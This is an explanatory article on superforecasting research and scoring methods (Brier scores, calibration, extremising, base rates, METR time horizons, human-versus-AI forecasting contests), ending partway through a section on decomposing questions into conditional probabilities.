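# Superforecasting practices and long-run technology questions: decomposition, updating and calibration

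## What is superforecasting, and how is a probability forecast scored?

Superforecasting refers to the working habits of the people who did best in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They break a question into parts, look up how often similar things have happened, state a numerical probability and revise it as news arrives. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the team that found and studied these people, and Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner popularized the term. Others have since applied the habits to questions about technology, especially when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Nearly all the original evidence, however, concerns political and economic events less than a year ahead. For both short-range and long-range questions, saying that a habit improves forecasts means that it improves their scores.

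### The tournament

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies and wanted to know how much better forecasts of world events could get. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study named after the IARPA project, describes how five teams recruited thousands of volunteers, asked them roughly 100 questions a year, and sent forecasts every day to an independent evaluator. The benchmark was the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group, and IARPA's target was to beat the state of the art by more than 50%. IARPA's programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, lists George Mason University, the University of California at Berkeley, the Draper Laboratory and two private contractors as the five prime contractors.

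Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The team's error score was 60% lower than the benchmark's in the first year and 78% lower in the second, according to a passage from Tetlock quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The government case study gives a figure of about 70% after two years.

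Those margins are for the team's combined forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical volunteer's. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result toward 0% or 100%, so an average of 70% might be submitted as 90%. It also gave some volunteers an hour of training and put many of them into groups. At the end of each year, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and had them work together the next year. The winning margins reflect all of these practices combined, so they don't show which abilities or methods set the superforecasters apart.

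### What makes a question scoreable

A forecast can be scored only if the question specifies in advance a date by which the answer will be known, a criterion for what counts as yes, and a source that settles disputes about whether it happened. Forecasters say that a question *resolves* when its outcome is known. One tournament question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. It has a deadline and a threshold, and news reports can settle it. Questions typically stayed open for about three months, and IARPA picked ones for which a sensible forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so that nobody could build a good record by forecasting near-certain outcomes.

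The question "When will AI match professionals at most work?" is hard to score because two people could watch the same events and disagree for years about whether it had happened. It doesn't specify which occupations count, whether "most" refers to occupations, tasks or hours worked, whether the professional is average or good, or who judges. Each set of answers makes a different question with a different probability. A "when" question also has no single probability, so the forecaster has to give one for each deadline (by 2030, by 2040 and so on) or a distribution over dates. Even a carefully worded version may take decades to resolve, or never resolve, and its forecasters can't be scored until it does.

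Short-term questions can also fail despite careful wording. The forecasting company FutureSearch used AI agents to write 1,499 questions with deadlines in late 2025, and an expert resolved a random 100 of them by hand. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 100 had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data for one, and the permitted sources never published the figures needed to resolve the other two. Metaculus, a forecasting website with human-written questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. If a few per cent of questions fail within three months, a question that has to survive thirty years of changing institutions and meanings is at much greater risk.

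### The Brier score

The usual measure of error is the Brier score, which a 1950 paper introduced for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and confusing them makes it easy to misread the literature. One squares the error on the event alone and runs from 0 to 1. The other, which IARPA used, adds up the squared errors on every possible answer and runs from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues use the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2016. If a forecaster gave 60% to his staying and 40% to his going, and he stayed, the forecast would score 0.16 on the first version and 0.32 on the second.

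- On the 0–1 version the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.
- On the 0–2 version it is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32.

If he had gone, the scores would have been 0.36 and 0.72. For yes-or-no questions, the second version always gives double the score of the first. Mellers and colleagues print the two-term formula but give its results as 0.16 and 0.36, which are the scores on the 0–1 scale.

On the 0–2 version, someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which Kokotajlo places around the middle of the tournament's forecasters. Someone who does the same at 93% scores about 0.13. The best superforecaster of the second year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, while even odds on every answer would have scored 0.53. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best AI system that Bosse and colleagues tested, scored 0.134 on the 0–1 version, equivalent to 0.268 on the 0–2 version. Comparing this with Lorch's score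 means little, because the two faced different questions and some questions are harder.

The tournament averaged scores over days as well as questions, so a forecaster's final score depended on both accuracy and timing. If a question stays open for 90 days and ends in yes, a forecaster who says 60% for the first 45 days and 90% for the rest scores 0.16 on each early day and 0.01 on each later one, an average of 0.085 on the 0–1 version. If the forecaster had moved to 90% only in the last week, the average would have been about 0.15.

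### Why honest probabilities score best

Squaring the error looks arbitrary, but it has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. On the 0–1 version, by the forecaster's own lights, stating 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 50% to play safe has an expected score of 0.25, and stating 100% to look decisive has one of 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects

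(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Many natural-looking scoring rules don't give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe. If the error were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect an error of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from saying 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate. Even when reporting their true beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score, someone who cares only about finishing first in a contest may do better by overstating every forecast and hoping to get lucky.

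### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines measures of two different abilities, *calibration* and *discrimination*, with a third part, *uncertainty*, which depends only on the questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

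To see the split, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* forecasts, let *f*ₖ be the probability stated there, let *o*ₖ be the share of the group's events that happened, and let *o* be the share that happened overall. On the 0–1 version,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

or in words, calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty.

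Suppose a forecaster gives five events a 90% chance, and three happen, then gives five others a 10% chance, and one happens. Four of the ten events happened overall, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The 90% group came true 60% of the time, a miss of 0.3, and the 10% group came true 20% of the time, a miss of 0.1. Calibration error is the average of the squared misses, (5 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.01)/10 = 0.05. Both groups' rates are 0.2 away from the overall rate of 40%, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25, and averaging the ten squared errors directly gives the same number.

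The table sets this forecaster beside two others on the same ten questions.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Always says 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Says 60% or 20%, with the same grouping | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. This forecaster still scores slightly better than the first one, who has some idea which events are more likely but is overconfident enough to lose that advantage.

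In *Calibeating*, the statistician Dean Foster and the game theorist Sergiu Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even ones. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even ones, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even ones, is badly calibrated but still beats the second with a score of 0.0625, because the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly and only the probabilities are wrong. Calibration is an even weaker test of expertise because Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, even if the person using it knows nothing about rain.

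Foster and Hart show how to correct the calibration of any stream of forecasts. Each time the forecaster says 90%, for example, their method replaces that figure with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the forecaster said 90%. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole calibration error, even if an adversary picks the weather. They call this "calibeating". (They call the rest of the Brier score the refinement score, which equals uncertainty minus discrimination, so lower is better. Bosse and colleagues use "refinement" for a measure on which higher is better.) Someone else can therefore correct a forecaster's bad calibration with arithmetic, given a long enough record, but relabelling cannot add discrimination that the original forecasts lacked. Forecasts about the arrival of advanced AI have no such record, since nobody has a series of resolved cases in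 which they said 30% about an event of that kind.

Telling good forecasters apart takes a long record because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question resolves only as yes or no, which doesn't show the underlying probability. Suppose the true chance on every question is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The first scores better by an average of only 0.01 per question on the 0–1 version of the Brier score, while the standard deviation of the gap on a single question is about nine times that. The lead reaches two standard errors after roughly 340 independent questions, so a tournament with 500 questions can detect it, but a single question about AI cannot.

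### Base rates, and the outside and inside views

The forecaster who always said 40% was using a *base rate*, which is how often events of the same kind have happened. A base rate is a good starting point, but it needs refining. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, as did 29% of the 1,499 in the FutureSearch set. Someone who knows only that a question appeared on Metaculus should therefore forecast 30%, which scores about 0.21 on average on the 0–1 version of the Brier score, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The difficulty is deciding which events count as the same kind. Mellers and colleagues give the yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million, based on the record from 1970 to 2007. A record that stopped in 2000 would give a far lower risk, and the data alone can't settle which period to use.

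In psychology, taking the *outside view* means judging a case by the record of similar cases, and taking the *inside view* means judging it by its own details. For the Assad question, a forecaster taking the outside view starts with how often rulers facing a civil war lose office within a given time. One taking the inside view looks at his army, his allies and the state of the front. Tetlock advises anchoring on the outside view and then adjusting, and the Good Judgment Project likewise trained forecasters to consider several classes of comparable cases before anything specific to the event. Kokotajlo, writing for a group that studies the future of AI, allows that the outside view may fail for some questions about advanced AI, where good comparisons are scarce. But people also called the war in Syria unprecedented and past averages useless for it, and he thinks the tournament proved such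 objections wrong in geopolitics more often than the people raising them expected.

### METR's time horizon

Much forecasting about AI now relies on the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed expressing what an AI system can do in units of human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals, times them on the tasks, and runs the AI system six times on each task. It then fits a curve for the system's probability of success against the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for the stricter version. The tasks are mostly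 in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check nearly all the answers.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours; the system usually finishes them several times faster. Its roughly even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR bases its times on people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee would need less than two hours for a task METR rates at two hours.

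Measurements of AI time horizons become less reliable for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours when Cotra (2026) discussed it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The frontier has since advanced. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report from The Information that puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week. Equal proportional increases in task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity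 of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons appeal to forecasters because a question about them can have the date, criterion and source that a question about "most work" lacks. The wording still needs care. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A question asking whether GPT-5's horizon exceeded three hours would have resolved no on the old tasks and yes on the new ones.

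## What distinguished the accurate forecasters in Tetlock's research?

Tetlock had been scoring political experts' forecasts for two decades before IARPA's tournament, and most of the experts barely beat guesswork. The better ones seemed to think differently from the rest, which gave him a hypothesis about what makes a forecaster accurate. The Good Judgment Project later gave him a much larger group of accurate forecasters to study and enough volunteers to run experiments.

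### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports a series of small tournaments he ran between 1984 and 2003. His summary on the University of Pennsylvania's page *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* lists 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, and 28,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions. The difference is probably only a matter of counting, since each prediction consisted of three probabilities.

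Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes how Tetlock tested experts. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with several benchmarks. The crudest, which he called a dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave each outcome a probability of one third. Another predicted that the recent past would continue. He also compared the experts with formal statistical models and a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

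The experts in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, who typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. They did worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, and much worse than statistical models. Neither experience nor forecasting in their own specialty made a difference to their accuracy. But they did far better than undergraduates, which popular accounts of the book tend to leave out.

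The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the chimpanzee was given three sensible outcomes to choose from, so it could never predict growth of a million per cent, and that the questions were so hard that knowledge had little chance to show. This is a fair defence of the experts against the chimpanzee, but not against the extrapolation rule, which faced the same questions and outcomes. A better defence is that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, and probably answered many questions without much thought.

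Better experts differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between the hedgehog, who knows one big thing, and the fox, who knows many. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes hedgehogs as experts who applied one analytical tool everywhere, often called things certain or impossible, and said "moreover" more than "however". Foxes drew on many sources and were comfortable with "maybe". As a group, hedgehogs were less accurate than random guessing, and they did especially poorly on long-term forecasts within their own field. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule, though not by much.

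Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their view of the situation were right, and how likely if it were wrong. Those answers determine how much the experts should revise their confidence in that view once the outcome is known. When events surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs 19%.

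Open-mindedness also had a drawback. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities for these scenarios should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and the foxes' was 2.09. The foxes could imagine how each scenario might happen and assigned it a probability accordingly. Even after they scaled their numbers back to a total of 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

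### What went with accuracy in the tournament

The Good Judgment Project could look for other differences because its volunteers took a two-hour battery of tests before forecasting. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made over 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. The analysis left out the superforecasters, whose second year was very different from everyone else's, but including them did not change the results.

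Differences in forecasting skill were real and fairly stable. Mellers, Stone and colleagues picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart in accuracy for the rest of the two years. The average forecaster scored 0.30 on the 0–2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, while spreading probability evenly would have scored 0.53. On three days out of four, the average forecaster gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%.

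The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy, with signs reversed from the original so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | No |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 | No |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | Yes |
| Pattern-recognition test (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 | No |
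| Political knowledge, year 2 test | 0.20 | No |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | Yes |
| Test of resisting an obvious wrong answer | 0.15 | No |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | No |
| Calling oneself a fox, not a hedgehog | 0.09 | No |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 | No |

Intelligence was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The correlation would presumably be higher among people of all abilities, because these forecasters were already clever. They scored well above Toronto undergraduates on a pattern test and about level with MIT students on a test of resisting obvious answers. The correlation among the forecasters also fell with practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

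The 2005 book's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs did not hold up very well. Calling oneself a fox had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy, which Mellers, Stone and colleagues did not count as significant. The related trait of actively open-minded thinking (looking for evidence against one's own beliefs) had a correlation of 0.10. The fox result may be weak partly because the project asked people to place themselves between fox and hedgehog in a single question. Still, a pattern-recognition test or a current affairs quiz would have been a better way to choose forecasters from this pool than a questionnaire about open-mindedness.

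The frequency with which people updated their forecasts was by far the strongest correlate of accuracy. Updating could improve forecasts, or keen and able people could simply update more. One result suggests that updating itself helps. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, the link with updating disappeared, while the other links remained strong. If frequent updaters were simply better forecasters, their first forecasts should have been better too. Their advantage came later, from new information or further thought. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues have since measured the frequency and the size of updates separately.

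In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock writes that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating and self-improvement, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence does. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim but found neither a source nor an explanation of how anyone measured perpetual beta.

Together, the measures had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy and accounted for about 41% of its variation. Mellers, Stone and colleagues note that the correlation would be lower on new data, since they fitted and tested the model on the same people.

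### What the experiments showed

The project assigned people to training and teamwork at random, so differences in accuracy between the groups can be attributed to these conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years. In the first year, some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability that taught them to look for comparable cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others took a course in building scenarios, and a control group took neither. Within each of these groups, some people worked alone, some worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and some joined teams that discussed questions on a website.

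Both courses improved accuracy, and the probability course improved it more. People who could see others' forecasts beat people who couldn't, and teams beat both. Discussion didn't produce groupthink, though that was a reasonable concern. Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, but they chose for themselves how much to comment.

The second year kept only the probability course and the teams, and added the superforecasters. These average Brier scores use the 0–2 scale, cover questions open for at least a month, and are grouped by when people made the forecast.

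| Year 2 group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the error by about 8% and teamwork alone by about 18%. Every group improved as the deadline approached, and superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as ordinary solo forecasters were in the last.

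To check whether training and teams worked just by getting people to put in more effort, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues controlled for when people first forecast and how often they revised. Both effects remained. Even with random assignment, the experiment can't show which part of being in a team helped, because it tested them all together. Team members shared news, argued, saw a team score on a leaderboard and had extra instruction in how to criticise each other usefully.

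Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years. By then the project had merged and rewritten the courses under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, which stands for ten principles. Although the training took less than an hour, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's each year.

To find out which principles helped, the project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and they tagged 69% of the explanations. According to Kokotajlo, only the principle labeled C, for comparison classes (taking the outside view), was significantly associated with better forecasts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for training itself, because the project assigned training at random, whereas forecasters chose when to look for comparable cases. Those who did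 so may also have been more careful in other ways.

People are also bad at reporting how they reasoned. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to the tags in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, and studied the written explanations instead. Their example is a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which at least gives a frequency to start from.

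Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier on 200 explanations, half with a comparison class and half without, and applied it to explanations from several tournaments. They used only the first explanation each person gave on a question. A second program rated how complex the reasoning was, and distinguished people who weighed opposing arguments from people who gave many reasons for one side.

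The better forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past and weighed opposing arguments more. The last finding fits the contrast between "however" and "moreover" in Tetlock's 2005 book, but it is based on what people wrote rather than how they described themselves. Tetlock may have been right about foxes, and a questionnaire may be a bad way to find them. Training and teamwork shifted people's explanations in the same direction, so at least part of this style can be learned. It is harder to say whether the change in style made them more accurate.

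Forecasters with these habits can still do badly on a single question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. On the 0–2 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

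### Were the superforecasters skilled or lucky?

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that the 60 superforecasters chosen after the first year went on to widen their lead. The top 2% of any group in a single year will include some lucky people, so their results would usually fall back toward the average the next year, but the researchers found no such regression to the mean. The superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions each, against 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6. They were better calibrated, but much of their advantage lay in discrimination.

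Kokotajlo describes the whole tournament slightly differently. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so there was some regression toward the mean. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. With that correlation, a group two standard deviations better than average in one year should be about 1.3 standard deviations better in the next.

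The superforecasters did not slip like that, probably because the project had put them in teams with each other and given them a flattering title, and they responded by working extremely hard. Luck alone could not have kept them on top, so their record shows that skill exists and lasts. But the project did not leave a similar group of top performers to carry on as before, so we can't tell how much of the superforecasters' second-year lead they brought with them and how much the elite teams added.

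### Less bias or less noise?

The project designed its training to correct biases, such as neglecting base rates. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, later research overturned part of this explanation for the forecasters' improvement. Ville Satopää and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, built a statistical model that divides a forecaster's errors among three sources. Bias is a consistent lean toward probabilities that are too high or too low. Lack of information means that the forecasts don't track what will happen. Noise is variation unrelated to what will happen, such as the effect of mood or of the last article the forecaster read. They found that training, teamwork and the elite teams all reduced noise, and that this accounted for more of the improvement than less bias or better information did.

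A simple calculation, not theirs, shows why noise matters so much. Suppose the right probability is *q*, and a forecaster's answers have a bias *b* and scatter randomly around their average with variance *s*². On the 0–1 version, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + b² + s².

If the right answer is 70%, someone who always says 90% has a bias of 0.2 and an expected score of 0.25. Someone who says 50% half the time and 90% the other half has the same expected score but no bias, so a review of their record for a systematic lean would not reveal their errors.

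This also suggests why comparison classes help. Two people who look up how often North Korea has launched missiles will start from similar numbers. If they instead try to imagine its leader's state of mind, they may start fifty percentage points apart, so at least one of them must be far off.

### Averaging, and pushing the average outward

Averaging forecasts also reduces noise, and it needs no training. Averaging ten forecasters whose random errors are independent cuts the *s*² term to a tenth of its size but leaves any shared bias unchanged. Tetlock's hedgehogs made large errors in different directions, so averaging helped them more than it helped the foxes. Collins reports that the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, whereas the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average.

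The Good Judgment Project also *extremised* its averages, pushing them away from 50%, so that 70% could become 90%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists the fine-tuning of the project's aggregation algorithms among the reasons it beat the crowd's simple average.

There are two good reasons to extremise an average forecast, though doing so can look like manufacturing confidence. First, the average can be too close to 50% because each person lacks information the other has. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each then learns a different, independent fact that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7 to 3 twice over, and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. Second, random errors pull the average toward 50%. If the right answer is 95%, for example, a forecaster has far more room to err low than high.

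A common way to extremise is to raise the odds to a power *a*, which turns an average *p* into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With *a* = 2, 70% becomes 84%. Turning 70% into 90% takes an *a* of about 2.6.

The right extremising power depends on how much the forecasters' knowledge overlaps. If all of them have read the same article and 70% is correct, submitting 90% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25 on the 0–1 version. The project could choose the power that would have worked best on resolved questions, but nobody can do that for a kind of question that has never resolved. Extremising also seems to add little for superforecasters, as one would expect of teams whose members have already told each other what they know. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community* that such algorithms have not generally made superforecasters significantly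 more accurate.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than professional analysts with access to secrets. It comes from a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who cited a participant in the Good Judgment Project. People usually support the claim with a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. The study used 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 to compare the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies, where analysts traded shares in outcomes for points. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

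But that method used a weighted and extremised combination of forecasts from ordinary volunteers, not just superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They concede that there are no data directly comparing superforecasters with analysts, and that the company's website had used imprecise language about this.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a critical review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), reports that volunteers trading in their own prediction market did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. These results suggest that the project's advantage came largely from how it combined forecasts, and that the analysts' thinly traded market was a weak way to combine theirs. Goldstein and colleagues also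 picked the winning method after seeing the results, although they reply that several other methods came within 2% of it.

Good Judgment can still argue indirectly that a superforecasters' market would have beaten the analysts' market. In the following year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and it did about as well as the method that had beaten the analysts. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it, because the questions were different and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

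The analysts' market was a reasonable benchmark, since it was more accurate than the agencies' written reports in one test. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" , five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the text implied. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth than these estimates by 0.114 on average.

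Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, was not persuaded that the market was more accurate. Its traders had volunteered, and people who enjoy forecasting with numbers may be better at it than the average analyst. Mandel also found that readers whose own forecasts were accurate tended to infer accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers, so the test may have measured the readers' accuracy as much as the reports'.

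In other research, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined about 2,000 forecasts that analysts made in intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination, with a tendency to underconfidence. Underconfidence is the easiest fault to fix, because extremising the forecasts (moving them closer to 0% or 100%) corrects it.

In a 2022 review, technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few fair comparisons between forecasters and experts outside government. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well, and in an unpublished extension of another, forecasters had an edge of about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the studies in the review contained no superforecasters, and that the best results come from using forecasters and experts together. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* still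 holds that generalists can beat experts, but calls for more research on the size of the advantage and the subjects where it applies. The 2022 reviewers suspected that machine learning might be a field where expertise helps, and superforecasters have since underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks.

So the 30% figure should not be used as a fact about superforecasters. The tournament still showed that volunteers reading public news, when their forecasts were combined with good methods, were more accurate than a prediction market of professionals who could read classified reports.

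### How AI forecasters compare

AI systems have now caught up with strong human forecasters on questions of this kind, closing most of the gap in about a year. In 2024, when the Forecasting Research Institute launched ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI systems on unresolved questions, superforecasters were clearly ahead of the best models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd but significantly worse scores than a group of expert forecasters.

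Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Around the time of Lu's study, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap had been about as small in the spring.

In September 2026 AI systems also took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. The bots' tie with Metaculus's professionals is better evidence of general skill than this victory, because winning in a large field always involves some luck, and a contest that rewards only the top places can favour bold forecasts over honest ones. But the tie doesn't establish how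 the same bots would do against teams of Good Judgment's superforecasters, who might be better or worse than the professionals on the same questions.

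## Does breaking a question into parts make the forecast more accurate?

Decomposition means answering a question by answering several smaller ones and combining the answers by a stated rule. Superforecasters do it habitually, but the tournament's experiments tested training and teams without isolating the effect of decomposition, so evidence on that effect has to come from other research. There is good evidence that decomposition improves estimates of large, unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, but the evidence on whether it improves probability forecasts for events is limited and mixed.

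### Rules for combining the parts

A forecaster can estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying others that are easier to guess. This is often called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, use the example of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies it would sell, yet they would happily rule out 100 million. Suppose 2 million people keep such animals and 1% of them would subscribe:

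circulation = keepers × share who subscribe = 2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000.

Other quantities break naturally into segments, which the forecaster adds:

total = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

If a firm expects to sell 100 machines in each of four regions, it expects to sell 400 in all.

When an event requires several things to happen, the forecaster multiplies conditional probabilities, judging each step on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened:

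P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

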